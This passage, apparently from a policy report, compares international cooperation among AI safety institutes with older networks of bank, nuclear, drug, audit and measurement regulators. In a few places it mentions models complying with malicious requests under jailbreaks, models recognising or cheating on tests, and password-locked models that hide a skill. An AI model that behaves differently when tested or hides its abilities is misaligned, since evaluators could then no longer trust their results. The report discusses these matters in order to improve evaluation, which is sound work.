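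Some security questions need classified testing. To test whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, evaluators have to know which of its answers are correct, and governments keep the correct answers secret. In November 2024, the same week it hosted the Network's launch, the US institute announced a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and other agencies to test models for such risks. CAISI's later agreements with developers also allowed for work in classified settings.

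A classified test can draw on better information than a public one, but other institutes can't easily check it because they may not see the questions, the correct answers or the model's replies. At most, a foreign institute might learn that the Americans found no serious increase in risk, and it would have to trust that finding. This secrecy conflicts with the Network's principle that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.

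Governments do have ways to share classified findings. The best known is the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Four of its five countries belong to the Network. Ten members form 45 possible pairs, and the Five Eyes connects six of them:

pairs among ten members = 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45

pairs among four members = 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6

Some of the other 39 pairs have security agreements of their own. Japan and South Korea, for example, share military intelligence with the United States. But a university-based institute like Singapore's, or a small evaluation team like Kenya's, would find it much harder to receive secret results than an institute that already works with its country's intelligence services.

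Even the list of models under test can be confidential. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan replied that the government didn't give a running commentary on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Other governments may know more than the public does. But when an institute publishes no results, an outside researcher can't tell whether it found nothing, found something it won't disclose, or never had access to the model.

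### Testing Chinese models without China

In September 2025 CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek alongside several American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's version of events. Lutnick used the findings to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

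The comparison may well be accurate, but its publisher belonged to a department that promotes American companies, and the minister in charge drew a commercial lesson from it. Other institutes have reason to check such a finding before relying on it, and here they can, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights. UK AISI also relied on open weights when it measured how far Chinese models lagged on cyber tasks. Competition between governments therefore makes joint work on public models more useful, since several institutes could test the same weights and publish any disagreements.

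They can't do this with an unreleased Chinese model. China signed the declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 but was not among the governments that launched the Network. In February 2025 China presented its own counterpart to the AI institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links existing universities and research bodies. If British testers found a dangerous ability in a Chinese model after its release, they would have no Chinese colleague within the Network to take the finding to the developer or the government in Beijing.

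American officials would object to admitting China because members could learn how to draw out a model's most dangerous cyber abilities, which a rival's military would want to know. The older networks eventually admitted countries that were rivals in other matters, but bank capital formulas had little military use. As a compromise, members could share standards and incident definitions with Chinese institutions but withhold detailed methods, in line with Thurnherr's three groups.

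The United States and China have begun talking outside the Network. On 25 September 2026, Washington announced a US–China channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Rivals can agree to warn each other about a runaway agent because it could harm both, and such a warning needn't include any test methods. The dialogue is evidence that competition doesn't rule out all cooperation, but it gives neither country a way to check the other's models.

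### Closer ties among fewer states

Security concerns have also led some institutes to work more closely together. On 25 May 2026 the UK and Australia signed a memorandum of understanding between their institutes. They promised to share information about frontier capabilities, exchange research findings and work on better evaluation methods, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The agreement also allows staff exchanges, which could help a young institute like Australia's learn how experienced testers work.

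The UK and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership on 13 October, the day after Narayan announced that Britain had kept its access to American models. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments say they will improve information-sharing, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They plan regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and will explore coordinated evaluations. The Network's mission statement contains nothing as specific about sensitive information.

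Both agreements help institutes share what Thurnherr calls high-trust information, which she thought they might exchange bilaterally with trusted allies. The agreements also show why a smaller group can be easier to manage. Two governments that already exchange intelligence have staff with security clearances, secure systems and long experience of each other's secrecy rules, so they don't have to wait for eight other members to develop these.

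But neither Australia nor Canada has a leading frontier developer, so these agreements mostly let Britain share what it has learned from American models. Britain may need permission from the developers, who have trade secrets to protect. If the information came from US intelligence, Britain would normally need the originating agency's consent to pass it on. The announcements don't promise Canadian or Australian testers access to any particular model.

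Cooperation has therefore continued in some areas despite security competition. The whole Network still works together on general methods, and it published its best practice document in July 2026, a few weeks after the US export order. Cooperation on sensitive findings seems to be deepening among a few states with existing intelligence ties. The public evidence may understate this, because it would probably not include any classified joint tests between Britain and the United States.

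The smaller group is also exposed to American decisions. Britain has the best-funded institute, belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and had tested Anthropic's earlier models, yet it had to negotiate over access to new ones. Members outside the Five Eyes have even less reason to count on access. For now, most of them are more likely to receive a warning about a frontier model than a chance to test it before release.

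## Did the older networks start with the same weaknesses?

It is fairer to compare each field when its regulators began to cooperate than to compare a network founded in 2024 with today's Basel Committee, which has had half a century to work on its standards. When bank supervisors began to cooperate, they were almost as unready for common standards as AI institutes are now. Medicines regulators already had decades of experience. Nuclear regulators were in between, having licensed reactors for years before anyone could estimate how likely a serious accident was.

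| Field | National controls | Cooperation begins | First common technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Long established, but very different from country to country | 1974 | Capital standard, 1988 |
| Medicines | US laws of 1938 and 1962, European directive of 1965 | 1990 | First guidelines, 1993 |
| Nuclear reactors | US law on civilian licensing, 1954 | Technical committee, 1973; joint design reviews, 2006 | Comparisons of computer predictions, from 1975 |
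| Frontier AI | First institutes announced 2023, EU AI Act 2024 | 2024 | Joint tests, 2024; best practice document, 2026 |

### A club of bank supervisors

The Basel Committee began as something like a club whose members wanted to exchange ideas and information, as Drach (2018) shows from central bank archives in *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*. The central bank governors who set it up after the Herstatt failure did not ask it to write common rules. Supervision differed radically between countries, and nobody offered specific training in it. About half the members came from central banks' foreign exchange departments. Much of this would also describe the AI institutes' Network, except that the Basel supervisors already had real authority in their own countries.

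The Committee began to work seriously on bank capital only after the Latin American debt crisis of 1982. Paul Volcker, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, won it a stronger mandate in 1984, but Japan, France and Germany opposed a common standard. In January 1987 the American and British regulators announced a joint proposal. They could have applied it to foreign banks in New York and London, which gave the other countries a good reason to agree. Commercial pressure, as well as agreement among specialists, therefore helped produce the 1988 Accord.

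The Accord was also crude. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) used only five risk weights (0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%) and conceded that they involved "broad-brush judgements". A loan to a thriving company needed as much capital as a loan to one close to bankruptcy. For loans of more than a year to other banks, the weight depended mainly on whether the borrower's country belonged to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries:

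capital for 100 lent to a bank inside the OECD = 8% × 20% × 100 = 1.6

capital for 100 lent to a bank outside the OECD = 8% × 100% × 100 = 8

South Korea joined the OECD in December 1996, and its banks moved from the second line to the first. Within a year the country needed a rescue from the International Monetary Fund.

The Basel Committee's members had not resolved all their disagreements. They could choose between two methods of measuring the risk on swaps and options, and one country used a footnote to object to the definition of capital. But every supervisor now used the same basic calculation and the same pass mark. In September 1993 the Committee confirmed that the G10 countries' main international banks were meeting the minimum, according to *History of the Basel Committee*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee. So a network can agree on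 a pass mark before its members can measure risk well, if they accept a rough one and can enforce it.

### When banks measured the same risks

The Committee later tried to make its formula more precise by letting large banks use their own statistical models, first for trading risks in 1996 and then for loans under Basel II in 2004. This created a new problem, because two banks with identical assets could now calculate different capital requirements. In 2013 the Committee published three studies that measured how much those requirements differed.

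The Basel Committee's July 2013 study of loans, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, covered 32 banking groups from 13 jurisdictions. The Committee gave them a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. Each bank estimated how likely a default was for every borrower on the list to which it was exposed. Most also estimated what share of the money they would lose in a default during a downturn. These two estimates largely determine a loan's risk weight. Because the banks were rating borrowers from the same list, differences between them came from their methods rather than their customers.

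The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky those borrowers were. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of loss after a default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points.

To see what this meant for capital, the Committee assumed that every bank reported a ratio of 10% and recalculated it using the median bank's risk weights. Suppose a bank has 100 of capital and 1,000 of risk-weighted assets, of which 400 come from loans like those in the study. If its risk weights are 20% below the median, the adjustment is:

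adjusted risk-weighted assets = 600 + 400 ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 1,100

adjusted capital ratio = 100 ÷ 1,100 = 9.1%

For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio moved by no more than one percentage point. Of the other ten, only two saw their ratios fall, the lowest to 7.8%. The other eight had been more cautious than the median, so their ratios rose, the highest to 11.8%. The calculation assumed that the listed borrowers were typical of each bank's loans to governments, banks and companies, and that the bank's other risk weights were average. The effect would have been substantially larger if each bank's other loans had deviated in the same way.

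The Basel Committee's December report on trading, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), took a similar approach. In June, 17 banks from nine jurisdictions had run their own models on the same hypothetical portfolios of shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and credit contracts. For the broadest portfolio, the capital requirement ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, a threefold difference for identical holdings. When the Committee left out the more complex positions, the range was €8.6 million to €18.5 million. These gaps look wider than those in the loan study, but they concern a single portfolio, while the loan figures show the effect on a bank's whole capital ratio. In July the Committee had described the variation in its loan study and its first trading study as broadly similar.

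Some of the variation came from the regulators themselves. Supervisors multiply the output of a bank's trading model by at least three, and by more if they doubt the model. In the first study, of 15 banks, the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) attributed about a quarter of the variation in its diversified portfolio to these multipliers. The multipliers mattered much less in the December study, and most of the remaining variation came from modelling choices, such as how many years of market data a bank used.

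Measurement in banking was therefore still unsettled 39 years after the Committee's founding, even among banks whose supervisors had approved their models. The Committee didn't think all the variation was bad, since banks that used the same model might make the same mistake at once. But many people lost faith in the reported ratios after the financial crisis, and the 2017 reforms limited how much a bank could gain from using its own model. Once the new limit applies in full, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives.

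This is somewhat reassuring for AI institutes, since a network can do useful work even while its measurements disagree. But in the loan study, the banks disagreed most about governments, which rarely default, and during visits several said they had too little data on losses from such safe borrowers. More years of cooperation had not produced many more defaults to learn from. If the worst harms from AI are also rare, estimates of them could remain poor even after the institutes get much better at ordinary testing.

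The supervisors could find the problem more easily because they could compare confidential estimates from banks they already supervised, then visit 12 of those banks to ask about the estimates. An AI institute would need the developers' consent to do the same, except in the EU.

### Licensing reactors before anyone knew the odds

Early nuclear regulators could not estimate how likely a serious accident was. They asked engineers to imagine severe failures, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, and to show that the plant's safety systems could handle them. Until the late 1960s, engineers had neither usable data nor accepted methods for calculating accident risks, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

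Even the engineers' answers about particular failures were open to doubt. A reactor that loses its cooling water stops its chain reaction but still produces enough heat to melt its fuel, so an emergency system has to flood the core. Around the end of 1970, researchers in Idaho tested such a system on a small, electrically heated model, and most of the emergency water escaped through the model's broken pipe before it reached the core. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated the nuclear industry, replied that the model was too unlike a real reactor to prove much. AI institutes face a similar argument over whether the results of a simulated cyberattack predict what would happen in a real one.

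The United States already had more than 20 working power reactors. The AEC issued interim rules in 1971 and opened public hearings in January 1972. It expected them to be brief, but they took 125 days over a year and a half. Critics questioned the AEC's staff and contractors, and some experts from its own laboratories testified that they did not trust the calculations behind the rules.

The AEC issued its final rules in December 1973, before the science was settled. It lowered the maximum permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F (about 1,204°C). It also required companies to assume that a reactor would produce 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard estimate. When the Idaho researchers ran such a test with a nuclear core in December 1978, the fuel stayed much cooler than the licensing calculations had predicted. Regulators had added a safety margin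 to allow for what they didn't know, and they could impose it because a company needed their licence to run a reactor.

The AEC had meanwhile commissioned the first attempt to estimate the overall risk. In March 1972 one of its advisers, Stephen Hanauer, met Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor who would direct the study. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Hanauer found Rasmussen's plan persuasive but wondered whether they dared start the study before they really knew how to do it.

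Rasmussen's team used fault trees. An analyst starts with a disaster, lists the combinations of failures that could cause it, and works down to parts whose failure rates are known from experience. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000

If both pumps depend on a power supply that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 900. An analyst who overlooks one shared cause can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten, even with accurate figures for the pumps.

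The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years and cost $3 million. It put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one every 200 years for 100 reactors. Its executive summary compared nuclear accidents with other disasters and made the nuclear accidents look extremely unlikely. The AEC had wanted such a comparison because it promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it. By the time the final study appeared, Congress had split the AEC and given its regulatory work to the new NRC.

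Critics attacked the calculations so vigorously that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the group praised the method, but the study's summary had stated very low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified. The reviewers could not tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty.

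The NRC then withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. It also said, in a passage quoted by the campaign group WISE International, that it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. The power industry's research institute, EPRI, accepted most of the review but defended the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study could have understated the risk by at most a factor of four and had more likely overstated it.

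In March 1979, a few months after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident involved a small leak and operator mistakes, two kinds of failure that the study had identified as important. Regulators began to take the method seriously again, and it later became a standard part of American nuclear regulation.

Nuclear safety experts from several countries were cooperating throughout this period. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency set up a committee on the safety of nuclear installations in 1973, and from 1975 teams from different countries used their computer programs to predict the results of the same experiments. In some of these exercises, they had to submit their predictions before seeing the measurements. This resembles the AI institutes' joint testing, but the nuclear teams could compare every prediction with the experiment's actual result.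 The regulators' joint reviews of reactor designs, which people now cite as a precedent, began only in 2006.

### Drug regulators learned at home first

Drug regulators began to harmonise their requirements much later in their history. In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous chemical, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Companies didn't have to prove that the drug worked, and their applications took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time.

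The second reform also followed a disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly outside the United States. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to show through well-controlled studies that their drugs worked, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling them. The FDA also had to re-examine drugs it had allowed since 1938. By 1984 it had reviewed more than 3,400 products and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. The review gave the agency long experience of telling good evidence from bad.

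The European Community's first medicines directive, adopted in 1965, barred companies from selling a medicine in a member state without that state's authorisation. Further directives in 1975 set common testing requirements and created a committee of national experts. Even then, a company with approval in one country could expect objections from others.

When regulators and industry founded ICH in 1990, the American safety law was 52 years old, the effectiveness law 28 and the first European directive 25. The agencies had reviewed thousands of applications and had established practices to compare. Governments launched the AI Network only a year after they announced the first two institutes. The agreements that experienced regulators reached through ICH therefore give little reason to expect the same from new ones.

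### Rivals inside the older networks

The older networks mostly started among allies and admitted rivals later. The BIS's *History of the Basel Committee and Its Membership* (2001) lists neither China nor Russia as a member. Both joined the Committee in 2009, after the financial crisis had made its membership look too narrow, and by 2013 their officials sat on the working group that ran the loan study. China's securities regulator joined IOSCO in 1995, and its medicines regulator joined ICH in 2017. Russia's medicines regulator became an ICH observer.

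Nuclear regulators included rivals earlier in their joint work. China and Russia were both among the first ten countries in the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, and both had their own designs to discuss there.

Political conflict has interrupted cooperation even among members of the older networks. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Bank for International Settlements suspended the Russian central bank's access to its meetings and services, and the Nuclear Energy Agency suspended Russia's membership.

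China's absence from the AI Network is therefore normal for a young network, but it is a bigger problem than it was in banking. Chinese banks had little international business in 1974, so the Basel Committee could leave China out and still cover nearly all the banks it was concerned about. By contrast, Chinese developers already make some of the world's most capable AI models.

### How American inspectors reached Chinese audit files

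Chinese officials also cited national security in the longest dispute between the United States and China over regulatory access. Companies that sell shares to the American public need an accounting firm, called an auditor, to check their accounts. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect these auditors, including foreign ones. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers, which record what the auditor checked and how.

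Many Chinese companies listed their shares in New York, but their auditors worked in mainland China or Hong Kong, and the Chinese government would not let the inspectors in. Chinese officials argued that the auditors' working papers might contain state secrets, which Chinese law defines broadly. Rules issued in 2009 required auditors to keep the papers for overseas listings inside the country. Any foreign inspection had to rely mainly on Chinese regulators or on their findings.

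Existing agreements with China did not give US regulators full access to audit papers. China's securities regulator signed IOSCO's memorandum in 2007, promising to help foreign regulators with investigations, but after a series of accounting scandals at Chinese companies, the SEC couldn't get the papers it wanted. In 2012 it brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms, and four of them paid $500,000 each to settle in 2015. The PCAOB signed its own memorandum with the Chinese authorities in 2013, but this covered only documents for particular investigations, not regular inspections.

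In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. The US Senate unanimously passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act the following month, and it became law in December. The Act required the SEC to ban US trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Neither agency could waive the ban for diplomatic reasons.

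The PCAOB formally declared in December 2021 that it couldn't inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. From March 2022 the SEC published the names of the companies affected, eventually more than 150. The first bans would have come in 2024, and Congress was considering bringing them forward by a year.

On 26 August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement that allowed the PCAOB to choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete working papers, keep the information it needed and interview the auditors' staff. More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, examining eight audits by two firms. In December the board announced that it had obtained full access for the first time. It later reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

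The timing strongly suggests that the threat of losing the American market worked where professional cooperation had failed. Other things may have helped, including China's weak economy in 2022 and its wish to keep foreign investors. China also reduced what it had at stake. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have put some of the most sensitive files beyond the inspectors' reach.

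No AI institute can apply quite this kind of pressure. The EU comes closest, because it can fine developers and withdraw their models from the market. But the Commission has discretion over these penalties, whereas the American law made a ban automatic, which left Beijing little hope of negotiating a quiet exception. If the EU wanted to test models before release, it would also be asking for more than the PCAOB did, because an audit inspection covers a company's past accounts, while an unreleased model may have abilities that a government wants to keep from rivals.

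Britain could copy the legal design without turning UK AISI into a regulator. The PCAOB reports whether it has been able to inspect, and the law sets out what the SEC must do next, so the PCAOB doesn't ban a company's shares itself. Parliament could similarly make it illegal to sell a frontier model in Britain if UK AISI reported that it had been unable to test the model. But the threat would be weaker, because the largest American developers need British customers much less than many Chinese companies needed American investors. A ban would also hurt the British businesses that use the models, just as delisting would have hurt American shareholders.

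### Which weaknesses will pass with age?

The history of the three fields helps to separate the problems of a new field from those that are likely to last.

| Weakness of the AI institutes | Did the older networks start with it? | Is time likely to cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators get different results from the same model | Banking and nuclear safety had similar problems | Partly, through shared methods |
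| No agreed pass mark | Yes in banking, for 14 years | Possibly |
| A major rival outside the network | Usually | Possibly, but it depends on politics |
| Few legal powers at home | No | No, governments would have to legislate |
| A product that can change within weeks | Bank portfolios also change constantly, drugs and reactors much less | No |
| Test methods that could help an attacker | Rarely | No |
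| Most leading companies answer to one government | No | Only if other countries develop comparable companies |

Legal power is the clearest difference between the older regulators and the AI institutes that isn't due to the institutes being new. The Basel supervisors, the FDA and the AEC all had authority over companies when the regulators' measurements were still poor, and they used it to demand data and impose safety margins while the science improved. Most AI institutes have to improve the science without that authority.

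Measurement is harder to classify. Institutes can fix software faults and agree on prompts within months, as their joint exercises showed. Time may not help as much with models that recognise when they are being tested, since newer models may be better at this. Nuclear engineers also faced great uncertainty, but equipment such as a cooling pump does not behave differently when it is being tested.

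A critic could still object that AI institutes don't have decades to mature. The Basel Committee took 14 years to produce its first capital standard. At the recent rate of about one new leading model every seven weeks, about 100 models would take the lead in that time. The older fields also made many of their biggest advances after disasters that their institutions survived and could learn from. If an AI system could cause far more harm than those disasters did, it would be reckless to wait for the equivalent of thalidomide or Three Mile Island.

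The institutes can move faster by borrowing methods that other fields took decades to develop, such as confidence intervals and blind comparisons between laboratories. They can also repeat a test in days, whereas nuclear engineers waited years for a single large experiment. The Network published its best practice document 20 months after its launch. But the institutes can't borrow experience of how often a given test result leads to real harm, which drug regulators and bank supervisors took longest to build up.

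Governments can provide legal powers much sooner than that. The American audit law took seven months from the Senate's vote to the president's signature, and the agreement with China followed 20 months later. Regulators can use such powers before the measurements are good by requiring a wide safety margin and relaxing it as evidence comes in, as the AEC's emergency-cooling rules show.

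## What kinds of cooperation suit bodies without regulatory powers?

National measurement laboratories have no power over companies, but they already rely on each other's results. Each laboratory keeps its country's most accurate standards for quantities such as mass, length and voltage, and calibrates other people's instruments against them. In 1999, representatives of 38 countries and two international organisations signed an arrangement to recognise each other's measurements, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021). The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM, from its French initials) drew up the arrangement, which is usually called the CIPM MRA. By November 2026 it had 262 participants and a public list of 26,448 measurement services (BIPM, *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*).

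Two of these laboratories already have ties to AI institutes. NIST, the American laboratory that designed the arrangement's database, is CAISI's parent agency. The French laboratory, LNE, belongs to INESIA.

*Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), an arrangement published by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), states that it isn't a treaty and creates no binding obligations in national or international law. It covers only the institutes that sign, so a regulator in the same country can still reject a foreign certificate. But the arrangement is supported by a treaty, the Metre Convention of 1875, under which member states pay for BIPM as a permanent organisation that coordinates the work. The AI institutes' Network has no similar treaty-funded organisation.

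### How the laboratories check each other

A committee of specialists chooses a measurement that will test the main methods in its field. One laboratory organises the comparison and writes the protocol. An item such as a weight or an electrical resistor then travels from laboratory to laboratory, or each laboratory sends its own item to the organiser. Each laboratory reports a value and a detailed estimate of its uncertainty, and the organiser leaves out any value without that estimate.

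The committee usually derives a reference value from the participants' own results. For each laboratory it then publishes two numbers, the deviation and the 95% uncertainty of that deviation:

deviation = laboratory's value − reference value

BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets rules that make it hard for a laboratory to adjust its result after seeing the others. If a value looks odd, the organiser asks the laboratory to check for numerical errors but doesn't reveal the size or direction of the discrepancy. If the laboratory finds no error, the value stands. It can later withdraw a poor result only if something other than its own performance explains it, such as a damaged item. In the Network's first joint exercise, by contrast, Singapore's team knew the other scores while it looked for its mistake.

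Each laboratory then lists the services it wants others to recognise, with a stated uncertainty for each. Experts from the laboratory's region review every entry, followed by experts from other regions. Peers also review the laboratory's quality system at least every five years, according to BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023). When a comparison contradicts an entry, the laboratory can state a larger uncertainty or withdraw the service. If the problem remains after six months, the regional organisation must ask for the entry to be suspended. The system needs no authority over firms because the penalty applies to the laboratory's own listing.

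### Ten laboratories and one kilogram

A recent comparison included laboratories from the United States, China and Taiwan. Since 2019 the definition of the kilogram has rested on a constant of physics rather than a metal cylinder in France, so any laboratory with the right equipment can produce its own. Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026), in *Key comparison of kilogram realizations*, describe how ten laboratories did this. Nine sent weights to the BIPM, which was the tenth participant and compared them all. Five of the results were:

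| Laboratory | Deviation from the reference value (micrograms) | 95% uncertainty (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|
| United States (NIST) | −4.3 | ±23.6 |
| Germany (PTB) | −7.8 | ±24.1 |
| Canada (NRC) | +20.2 | ±19.8 |
| China (NIM) | −21.5 | ±57.2 |
| Switzerland (METAS) | −40.4 | ±107.5 |

The American and Chinese results differ by 17.2 micrograms, or about 17 parts in a billion. The standard uncertainties of the two measurements were 13.5 and 29.3 micrograms, so:

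95% uncertainty of the difference = 2 × √(13.5² + 29.3²) = 65 micrograms

The gap is well within that range, and neither country has to rely on the other's assurance. Canada's deviation slightly exceeds its own uncertainty, which should happen by chance in about one result in 20. The ten results together passed a consistency test.

China sent two weights for the comparison, and their results disagreed by 195 micrograms. The Chinese laboratory rechecked its figures and found nothing wrong. The organisers suspected that one weight had changed after its first weighing, and the laboratory agreed to leave it out.

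The laboratories' methods don't yet produce kilograms that agree closely enough for each laboratory to rely on its own. Until they do, the laboratories base their calibrations on a "consensus value", which they update after each comparison. The BIPM calculates it as the average of the last three reference values and gives it an uncertainty of 20 micrograms. AI institutes could use similar provisional values while their own methods improve.

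### What would AI institutes measure together?

The obvious shared item is a model with public weights. In some ways it would be better than a metal weight, because every copy is identical and doesn't wear in transit. The measurement laboratories allow up to 18 months for an item to circulate, but ten AI institutes could download the same file and start on the same day. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, already uses an open model in a related way. MLCommons included OLMo v1.0 as a control because a trusted nonprofit had built it with open training data, and because it was older and less optimised for safety, so its results would show how hard the benchmark was.

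Open models may be too weak to show whether an institute can test the newest closed ones. Several institutes could instead test an unreleased checkpoint that stays frozen for a month, but the developer would have to agree and, for American models, perhaps the US government would too.

Another option is to test a model that researchers have trained to show a certain skill only when the prompt contains a password. The organiser would know what the model could do, and could measure how much of the skill each institute drew out without the password. This would partly make up for the lack of a sample with a known value, although a planted skill may be easier or harder to find than one hidden for other reasons.

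The institutes would need two rounds of testing. In the first, they would all use the same prompts and settings, which would expose faults in the software. In the second, each would use its own best methods, which would show how good it was at elicitation.

An average would be a poor reference value for the second round. Suppose three institutes each run 100 attempts at the same simulated cyberattack, and the model succeeds 60, 55 and 20 times. The average is 45%, but an attacker could use the best of the three methods, so 60% is the more useful figure (after a check for cheating). The third institute falls short of it by 40 points, with a 95% uncertainty of:

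2 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100) = 13 points

Under rules like those the laboratories follow, this institute could improve its method, warn readers that its scores may be about 40 points too low, or stop offering the test.

The resulting list would describe the institutes, not the models they test. This avoids much of the difficulty with changing products, because an entry such as "measures refusal rates in Korean to within 5 points" would stay valid when a developer released a new checkpoint. Entries would still need review more often than every five years, since newer models may cheat on tests or recognise them in ways that older methods miss.

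Agreeing on what the numbers mean would be much harder. The kilogram laboratories know what mass is, but *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI evaluation makes little use of measurement science and produces results that nobody can properly compare. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that AI evaluation generally lacks standardisation, repeatability and precision, and argues that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. Comparisons between institutes would help with repeatability, but even if all ten institutes got the same score on a chemistry exam, that wouldn't show that the exam predicts real harm.

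The measurement laboratories run "pilot studies" to work out what to measure in a new field or to train staff, and don't normally treat the results as enough to support a listed service. The Network's joint exercises so far have been pilot studies in this sense. Members could start their list of services with narrow, repeatable tests and leave off broad judgements about whether a model is dangerous.

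### How chemical regulators accept each other's data

A pesticide company that wants to sell the same product in Germany and Japan needs safety studies for both countries. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, the company can have a study done once, for example at a laboratory in India. The laboratory follows an OECD test guideline and the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice, including those on record-keeping and staff responsibilities, and the Indian authorities inspect it. German and Japanese regulators must then accept the study as evidence, but each country still decides whether to allow the pesticide.

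Governments built the system in stages. A 1981 decision by the OECD's governing council established the duty to accept data. According to *Mutual acceptance of data*, the council decides by consensus and its formal decisions bind all members. In 1989 the council told members to monitor laboratories through inspections and audits of particular studies. It also limited the duty to data from countries whose authorities do this, according to the Government of Canada. Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997, and OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) lists seven of them as full adherents, including Brazil, India and Singapore.

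The inspections were justified because a common method is of little use if the laboratory never carried out the test. In the 1970s, American investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a large private laboratory, had fabricated safety data for chemicals and drugs.

| Part of the chemicals system | Does it need law? | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Common test methods | No | The Network's best practice document, for some automated tests |
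| Inspection of laboratories | Partly, since inspectors need a right of entry, though laboratories can also agree to it as a condition of taking part | None |
| Duty to accept foreign data | Yes, a binding decision | None |
| Duty to produce safety data | Yes, national law | The EU's AI Act; bills in the US Congress |

The OECD estimates that its system for mutual acceptance of chemical safety data saves €309 million a year by avoiding duplicate tests, but companies would hardly pay to repeat tests in several countries if regulators didn't demand them. According to an OECD list of its decisions, its council decided in 1982 that before a new chemical is marketed, there should be enough information to assess its hazards meaningfully. An agreement among AI institutes to accept each other's test data would save much less where no law requires the data.

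The system is still a more realistic goal than mutual recognition of verdicts, because governments that disagree about acceptable risk can use the same study without agreeing on a pass mark. Many already have experience of this, since seven of the Network's ten members belong to the OECD and Singapore has joined the chemicals system separately.

### Competing plans for the Network

The least demanding proposal would make the Network a scientific body that writes methods. Its members moved in this direction when they renamed it. Adan and colleagues saw it as a forum for consensus on safety practices, and thought others should decide how much risk to accept, since that depends more on values than on evidence. This division would help a network of researchers avoid political disputes, but somebody would still have to set the limit on acceptable risk.

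A scientific body also needs staff to run comparisons and keep records. *Safer together* sets out three ways to organise a secretariat. Members could take turns hosting it, which would spread influence but lose experience at each handover. One country could host it permanently, but might seem to favour its own priorities. An intergovernmental organisation such as the OECD could also host it, with more legitimacy but more bureaucracy. The BIPM's role in measurement most resembles this third option. After the dispute over British access to American models, members may care more about a host's neutrality than they did in 2024.

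A second group of proposals, including the common metrics that CSIS wanted, would have the Network supply standards for regulators to adopt. Fort (2024) suggested in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that the institutes contribute their expertise to bodies like the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO standards are voluntary but can become binding when a law refers to them. ISO typically revises its standards every five years, too slowly for tests of frontier models. Formal standards would suit procedures that change less often, such as how to report a result or qualify a laboratory.

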